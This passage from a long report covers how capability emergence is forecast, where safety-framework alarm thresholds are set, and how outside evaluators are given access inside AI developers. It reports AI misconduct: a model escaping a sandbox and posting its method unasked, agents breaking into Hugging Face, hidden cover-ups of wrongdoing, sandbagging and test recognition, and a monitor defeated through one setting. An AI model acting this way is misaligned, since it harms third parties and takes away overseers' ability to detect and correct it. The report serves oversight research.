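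| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second model series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper emphasises the first prediction, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The last prediction was 19% too high. The largest model used only about two and a half times as much compute as the next largest, so these results are little evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be. They do show that small models made measurable progress on Emoji Movie, a task that researchers had cited as an example of an emergent ability.

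On another group of tasks, which required models to learn unusual patterns from a few examples, progress sped up in a way that the formula did not predict. The researchers call this "accelerated emergence". If the usual formula holds, log(−log PU) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. On five of the eight tasks, it fell faster and faster. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes on some measurements.

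Errors that compound over many steps can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that, if each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the model. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with one working better in small models and another improving faster with size until it takes over.

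In an invented example, the first mechanism has a −ln PU of 8 in the smallest model, and this falls by 20% each time the model doubles in size. The second starts at 20 and halves with each doubling. The first mechanism does better in the two smallest models, with success rates of 0.03% and 0.17%. A forecaster who saw only these two models would see no sign of the second mechanism and, by extending the trend, would predict a success rate of 3.8% for a model 16 times as large as the smallest. At that size, the second mechanism succeeds 29% of the time.

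A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better than the usual formula, but more flexible curves often fit better. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that such mechanisms exist in the network. If the mechanisms do exist, measuring the success rate more precisely won't make the forecast reliable.

The hacking tests of 2026 include a case in which rare successes came before a large jump. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview did so reliably in a formal version of the task. If "several hundred" means 400, a tester who made only 50 attempts with Opus 4.6 would have had about a 78% chance of seeing no successes. The two successes were a warning, but testers can't predict from one model's success rate how soon a later model will do better.

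Making many attempts is practical only for short tasks. If each attempt takes an hour, 100,000 of them take more than 11 years of computer time. The method also does not work for multiple-choice tests, because guessing produces far more correct answers than a rare ability would.

### Yampolskiy's case against reliable monitoring

Yampolskiy argues that no monitor, whether a person or another AI, can reliably predict all of an advanced system's capabilities before they appear. The formal definition of monitorability in the paper is

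M(A): I → P(U),

where A is the AI system, I is the set of possible inputs, U is the set of advanced capabilities, and P(U) is the set of all their combinations. For each input, the monitor has to predict which combination of capabilities the system could show. Monitorability is high only if these predictions are accurate and confident for every input.

A monitor that correctly predicts each of 20 capabilities has also predicted their combination, although Yampolskiy treats the number of possible combinations, more than a million, as part of the difficulty. The requirement to be right about every input is much harder to meet, since nobody can test every possible prompt. A monitor that warned of nine out of ten dangerous abilities would fail this requirement but would still be worth having.

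Krajewski and colleagues predicted larger models' average scores to within a few points without training those models first, so at least some properties of a model can be forecast. This counts against one argument that forecasting is impossible, which relies on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. He argues that for some systems, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. This may still be true of a model's exact response to a particular prompt.

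Developers can assess a system during training without stopping its learning by testing a saved checkpoint while the run continues. The related argument that monitoring requires stopping the learning is stronger for systems that keep learning after release, because tests during training may miss what they learn later. That is a good reason to continue monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring is impossible.

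The closest thing to a mathematical proof concerns hidden backdoors. Yampolskiy cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how a malicious trainer can build a classifier that changes its answer when someone makes a small, secret change to the input. In the stronger version, even a person who can read all of the classifier's code cannot efficiently tell it from an ordinary one. This limits what inspection can detect, but the result concerns behaviour that someone deliberately hid. It does not show that abilities which develop in ordinary training are equally hard to detect.

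Deception by the model itself is a more general problem. Yampolskiy warns that a system could cooperate until it has enough power to turn against its operators, or could behave differently when it recognises that it is being observed. Every forecast in this section assumes that measured scores reflect what the model can do. If a model deliberately fails tests, the curve and the prediction will both be too low.

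Yampolskiy also states that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition". On that definition, an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it, so the claim doesn't establish whether any particular ability is predictable. Yampolskiy accepts that some specific capabilities may be predictable. He also considers the objection that smaller models already had early forms of the abilities that surprised people, and replies that this does not help with abilities that nobody tests for. This reply is the strongest part of his argument. A model might succeed at a task once in a thousand attempts, but its developer can't notice this if it has never thought to test that task.

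### What a forecast needs

All the methods that extrapolate scores need a named task, a test for it, and some measurable progress before the ability becomes usable. They differ in where they measure that progress.

| Method | Progress it needs | Longest tested forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from training compute | Scores at least 5 points above chance | 6.7 times the compute |
| Trend across existing models | Rising scores on the benchmark | About one year |
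| Fine-tuning | Scores that rise after fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Repeated sampling | A few successes in up to 100,000 attempts | About 2.5 times the compute |

Partial progress does not guarantee that the ability will follow. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested an internal warning sign of induction on models whose data or design prevented them from learning induction. The sign gave no false alarms in ten runs on simple artificial languages, but it gave one in all ten runs on a language where the early mechanism was useful on its own. When a combination of internal signs was required, there were no false alarms in either case.

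RL causes the most trouble for forecasts that use only pretraining compute or loss. For example, a forecast based on pretraining loss would give GPT-4o and o1 the same score. A trend over time can include gains from RL, but only if enough of the earlier models used it. Repeated sampling may work better, since RL can reward a correct answer that a model produces only rarely. But the initial success rate doesn't show how far training will raise it. The late checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, for example, improved greatly from a very low start.

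New tools can also make a forecast out of date without any change to the model. In Apollo Research's forecasts, agents with optimised tools and prompts reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, and simple agents reach it 22 months later, in January 2028. To estimate the risk from a model already in use, a developer therefore has to repeat the forecast when a much better tool becomes available.

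Developers have no scores to extrapolate for an ability nobody has named, so they usually discover it by watching what a model does. In one test, researchers at Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer environment and send a message to the person running the test. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the researchers had not planned a test for it.

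Anthropic began using early versions internally before it understood how much risk they posed. Its automated audits during training could not properly reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents happened. Some behaviours were also too rare for a small set of tests to find. In records of coding sessions, the company found clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing at a rate below one in a million. Even at one in a million, a monitor would have to examine about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

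Once someone has seen an unexpected behaviour, the developer can write a targeted test for it, as Anthropic did after these incidents. A developer that has kept its older models can also run the new test on them to find out whether the behaviour was already becoming more common. The results may come too late to warn about the current model, but the developer can use them as starting points for a forecast about the next one.

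## Repeated tests for dangerous capabilities

A developer that has written a test for a dangerous ability can run it on every later model. The leading companies set out how they do this in safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing the most severe risks from their models. The developer first chooses an ability and decides how much of it would be dangerous. It then builds tests and sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. It repeats the tests as its models improve and acts when a model reaches the threshold.

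### One turn of the cycle

OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two main danger levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a goal.

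Testing this definition directly would mean letting a model attack many real systems, so OpenAI uses substitutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests of Astra, a model then in development. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the benchmark had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

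The expert tests are the most informative because they come closest to the definition. Twenty flaws are too few for a precise score, since a model that succeeds on 10 of them could have a true success rate between 27% and 73%.

On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Three weeks later it restarted a large reinforcement learning (RL) run it had held back. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

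OpenAI responded quickly because it acted on the possibility of danger without waiting for proof. However, Astra might already have reached the Critical level when the alarm went off, so the alarm had no safety margin. Delaying the release protected the public from people who might misuse the model, but it gave less protection against harm the model itself might cause during training, which OpenAI treats as a separate risk.

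A developer that monitors only the models it considers capable will miss the ones it has underestimated. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

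### When developers have to test

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a schedule for reports but not for tests. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models. The report also covers any internal model that, in Anthropic's judgement, could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or by automating research. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale research on their own.

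Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Since the 30 days start at that determination, the public also has to wait however long Anthropic takes to recognise what the model can do.

These duties apply to models already in use, publicly or inside the company, so they don't cover undeployed checkpoints. In practice Anthropic does more. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes monitoring during training and a review before internal deployment. Developers still need to test the final version of a model after testing an early one. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap in ability between the version of Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the finished model.

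OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now monitors its models more closely during training. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. It looks for harmful behaviour, so it doesn't replace tests of ability, but it may expose an ability that nobody thought to test for.

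In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This would tie assessments to training, when new abilities arise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to an assessment | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Signs that a model may reach a danger level; under the September proposal, any frontier RL run |
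| Timing | Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses between them | Continuous monitoring of behaviour during the training and tests it covers |
| Models in training | Outside the policy's reporting duties until deployed | RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Internal use | Models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones | For Astra, all use with tools |

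The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay as needed if clear evidence shows that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. Otherwise, reaching a threshold does not automatically stop development.

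### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By their standard, a framework should name measurable indicators of risk and specify which safeguards must be in place when an indicator reaches a given threshold. The thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly.

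Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
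| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The third area includes continuous monitoring, which involves comparing results with thresholds set in advance. A company that copied every best practice in this area would still meet only about half of the standard. That share is lowest for risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

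Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company would score badly if it tested its models often without promising to, and well if it made promises and broke them. The grades also apply to 2025 policies, before Anthropic rewrote its framework and OpenAI expanded its monitoring.

### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

A safety margin has to cover growth in ability between tests, further growth while the developer responds, and any ability the tests failed to bring out. Suppose ability doubles every D months, tests are D₁ months apart, the response takes r months, and better elicitation would multiply the measured ability by g.

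In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level T. Its real ability is already g · T. The next test comes D₁ months later and sets off the alarm, and the response is complete r months after that. By then, the developer's best model has an ability of

g · T · 2^((D₁ + r)/D).

To keep this at or below the danger level, the developer has to set the alarm at

T = danger level / (g · 2^((D₁ + r)/D)).

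Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. With tests every three months, a one-month response and a g of 1.5, the margin is 1.5 × 2^(4/3.6), or about 3.2, so the alarm should be set at about 31% of the danger level.

If the danger level were a time horizon of 40 hours, for example, the alarm would go off at a measured horizon of about 12 hours. A model that just missed the alarm would have a true horizon of about 18.5 hours. Its successor would reach 33 hours three months later and set off the alarm, and the developer would have a 40-hour model a month after that.

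| Change to the example | Alarm level, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Tests every month | 45% |
| Tests every six months | 17% |
| Response takes three months | 21% |
| Ability doubles every six months | 42% |
| Better elicitation triples measured ability | 15% |

The formula also gives the time that a given alarm level leaves. With the same g and doubling time, an alarm set at half the danger level leaves only about six weeks in total for waiting until the next test and then responding.

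A low alarm level is inconvenient because harmless models will set it off. One solution is to use the first alarm only to start testing more often. In the example, a developer could test every six months until a model reaches 14% of the danger level, then test every month and begin the full response at 45%. Even if a model scored just below 14%, its successor six months later would not exceed 45%.

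All of this assumes that ability grows smoothly at a known rate. That assumption can fail badly. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, models went from succeeding twice in several hundred attempts to succeeding reliably within two months. The 3.6-month figure also comes largely from software tasks, and skill at biology or hacking may double at a different rate.

The formula also requires the danger level and the test result to be on the same scale. That is possible for time horizons, but nobody knows what score on a set of biology questions would mean that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer can still apply the same reasoning by estimating how many months models would take to get from the alarm to the danger level. If experts can't agree, the developer should use the shortest plausible estimate.

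The alarm threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. For Mythos Preview's time horizon, the upper end of METR's interval was 3.4 times the estimate. Allowing for an underestimate of that size would lower the threshold from 31% to about 9% of the danger level. Running a larger test would often take less effort than responding to the false alarms this would produce.

### Weak elicitation

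The factor g is hard to estimate because it describes ability that the testers have not found. A value of 1.5 equals about two months of progress at the current rate, and past gains have been much larger. In the experiment with running totals, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning model completed more than 25 times as many steps as its ordinary model. To allow for a 25-fold gain, the alarm would have to go off at about 2% of the danger level, which is too low to be useful. Developers should set the margin to cover ordinary improvements in prompts and tools, and retest every model in use when someone discovers a much better technique.

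Safeguards can also hide ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose Astra could solve 80% of the tasks in a hacking test and Sol 40%, and both refused at these rates. Astra would score about 7% and Sol 16%, so the more capable model would look less than half as dangerous. Refusal rates on ordinary test questions would differ, but refusals would still hide ability. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting Astra's hacking scores with the access it gives approved security specialists instead of the default settings.

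Good elicitation also takes time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a small number of tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Otherwise it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview. Ten days may be enough to confirm that a model's capabilities are on trend, but it is a short time to find the best way of using a new model, which users will keep looking for long after the release.

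### Models that recognise a test

A test can also miss a danger because the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. More effort on prompts and tools may not help, because the model may behave differently in tests than it does in ordinary use. It could deliberately fail a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, it could follow rules that it would otherwise break.

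Suppose that a model breaks a rule in a share b of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises a share w of the tests and always behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of

b · (1 − w).

If b is 10%, the measured rate is 5% for a model that recognises half of the tests and 0.5% for one that recognises 95% of them. A developer comparing the two models would see a tenfold improvement even though they behaved the same in real use. Enlarging the test would not remove this measurement artefact.

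After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved and added surrounding security systems as bait, which a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, which plausibly explains the result, but a model that recognised every test would also score zero. The result cannot show which explanation is right. OpenAI also says that the figures do not describe normal use.

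Anthropic acknowledges the same uncertainty in its August Risk Report. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then lists several ways the overall case could be wrong. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, the models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and abilities may change suddenly with scale. Sudden changes would also undermine a safety margin based on steady growth.

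Developers respond partly by relying less on staged tests. OpenAI's monitors examine Astra's reasoning and actions in real use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. If a model often breaks rules in real use but seldom in tests, the tests have missed some of this behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning can also reveal that it suspects a test, as long as it writes the suspicion down. Anthropic's policy calls for using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, in assessments of model behaviour. It also calls for exercises in which staff try to show that the company's auditing methods fail.

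These methods work better for behaviour than for ability. A model's ordinary work leaves a record of any rule it breaks, but may never show that it could design a weapon, so testers still have to ask it to try.

### Had Anthropic's models crossed the threshold?

Sometimes a developer has plenty of evidence and still can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models up to mid-July. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was going.

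METR reviewed this part of the report with access to a private version and other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

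The two findings about the July models are compatible, because a model should reach an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low. The company needs to know when this happens, or it may respond late or not at all.

Under Anthropic's policy, models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The dispute is over the second condition. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

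The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The policy does not specify which measure of progress to use or how certain Anthropic has to be. METR's later estimate of the ratio, based on AECI scores up to October, was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If these figures are read loosely as probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. The threshold would then have been crossed if the policy required only a realistic possibility of a doubling, but not if it required Anthropic to be confident of one.

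Anthropic also has to choose a baseline. The policy compares current progress with both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. A baseline that includes a slow period just before the acceleration makes the ratio larger. If AI was already helping during the baseline period, the ratio will be too small.

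The word "expect" leaves further room for disagreement. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a company that thinks this is at least close to meeting the condition. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

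The threshold is also rather high for an early warning. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold in that year, which would normally take three years.

Cotra assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for experiments contribute about equally to finding better algorithms. In this simple model, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple algorithmic progress. If AI made them four times as fast, algorithmic progress would double, but overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before, which is below the threshold. AI could therefore transform a company's research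 well before overall progress reaches the threshold.

Despite the vague threshold, the report received outside scrutiny because Anthropic let METR review it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also credits the company with revealing a lot of information it did not have to disclose. But Anthropic's policy makes a full external review automatic only if the company concludes that its models have crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, and that review may be private. Unless the trust steps in, Anthropic itself therefore decides whether the extra obligations apply to it.

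The disagreement also took time. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the July date, and time horizons currently double in slightly less time than that. Adding such a delay to the one-month response in the safety margin formula would lower the alarm from 31% of the danger level to about 15%.

Anthropic could avoid much of this by naming an index, a baseline period and a rule for uncertainty. For example, it could count the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 2, which would happen at an estimated ratio of about 1.4 if the interval were as wide as METR's. False alarms would be more common, but each could lead to a fuller review without stopping development.

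## Who gets to see the data, and on what terms

METR could dispute how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold only because the company showed it unpublished figures. Other outsiders must rely on released models and whatever the developers choose to disclose. An outside monitor would need five kinds of records to follow growth in ability as it happens.

| Record | What it can show | Why testing the released model is not enough |
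|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss curve | Whether base models are improving faster than before | Leading companies seldom release the base model |
| Closely spaced checkpoints | When an ability appeared, and how abruptly | The released model is a single point on the curve |
| Scores of unreleased models | How far the company's best model is ahead of its public one | The public may get the model months later, or never |
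| Compute use | Whether larger training runs explain faster progress | A score does not show what the model cost to train |
| Records of AI use inside the company | How much of the research AI does | A test does not show how staff use the model |

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much such records can add. Brinsa singles out the date when each model became available to most employees, which puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR used data on training compute to rule out faster growth in compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. In interviews, researchers gave other explanations. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

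Records of AI use are harder to interpret. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

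### Why testing the finished model is too late

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release by sending them prompts over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The break-in happened during internal testing, which by itself supports this claim.

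Apollo Research gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. Third, evaluation awareness makes test results less reliable, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the inside of the model.

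Giving outsiders earlier checkpoints would let them test models sooner, but it would not help them check a company's procedures. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found that changing one software setting caused the company's system to misclassify agents' activity, which made monitors much less likely to examine it. The fault was in the monitoring software, so no test of the model could have revealed it.

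An evaluator inside the company can still miss a lot. METR's exercise in March covered only part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models reached the internet from misconfigured tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

### The September commitments

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya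 Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

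METR's part comes closest to monitoring a model while it gains ability. METR plans to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (RL) run so far, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from the company's monitors. It will look for misaligned behaviour rather than measure how quickly ability grew, but the same checkpoints would also allow that measurement.

The other assessments also concern behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

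NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling different commitments, made under a White House accord.

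Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an offhand remark from appearing in a report as fact. But it also gives OpenAI some control over one of the main benefits of being on site, which is that employees may mention concerns they have not raised with management.

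### Two designs for outside assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, list seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle before an assessment begins.

| Question | Range of options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any of the developer's systems and practices | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
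| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed, flexible or unlimited period | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
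| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

They also recommend that a developer explain any refusal to provide information. The developer should have only a narrow right to redact, and should publish a plan for acting on the evaluators' recommendations. As the practice matures, evaluators should be able to take particularly serious unresolved problems to a government body.

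Quarterly reports are frequent enough to be useful, since time horizons currently grow by about 80% in three months. But the three recommended areas cover how a company controls the AI it uses, not growth in the AI's abilities. The paper does suggest extending assessments to any future commitments on the pace of development. Checking those commitments would require the records in the first table.

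Apollo Research proposes a narrower design in which evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this to scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control:

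1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that was aimed at subversion.

Evaluators can try to disprove a definite claim, and a single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. Confirming that claim is much harder, because even a large sample of sessions can miss a rare behaviour, and evaluators may not recognise every attempt they see.

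The same method would work for capability growth. A developer could claim that no checkpoint in a training run exceeded a given score, or that its rate of progress had not doubled. Evaluators would then know which records to ask for. However, checking claims reveals little about an ability nobody thought to make a claim about. Charnock and colleagues' broader design suits that problem better, because evaluators who are always present can investigate what they did not expect to find.

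### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed test of outside access so far is METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment took about 27 person-weeks, roughly nine times as much work as the March exercise.

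Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR called its access to internal data unprecedented. But METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked nor was allowed to try the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, although it has itself proposed tracking that division.

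METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

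Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, because a breakdown of which research methods produced the gains would help rivals, and publishing it could speed up the progress METR was there to measure. A single figure for yearly progress would reveal much less, but readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of this less revealing kind.

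The redactions matter most to readers where the published evidence is ambiguous. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave very different estimates of the acceleration, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR settled on roughly two partly because of evidence that nobody else can see. It says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team did not fully agree. Readers who might have interpreted the evidence differently cannot argue for their interpretation without seeing it. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

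METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". No outsider could have made that comparison without access to the private version.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make such access produce useful results. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that evaluators can be on site and still lack what they need. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

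A second evaluator can partly make up for redactions by examining the same confidential evidence. Apollo Research points out that a third party can review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. Two teams that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one. If they disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

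### What the law requires

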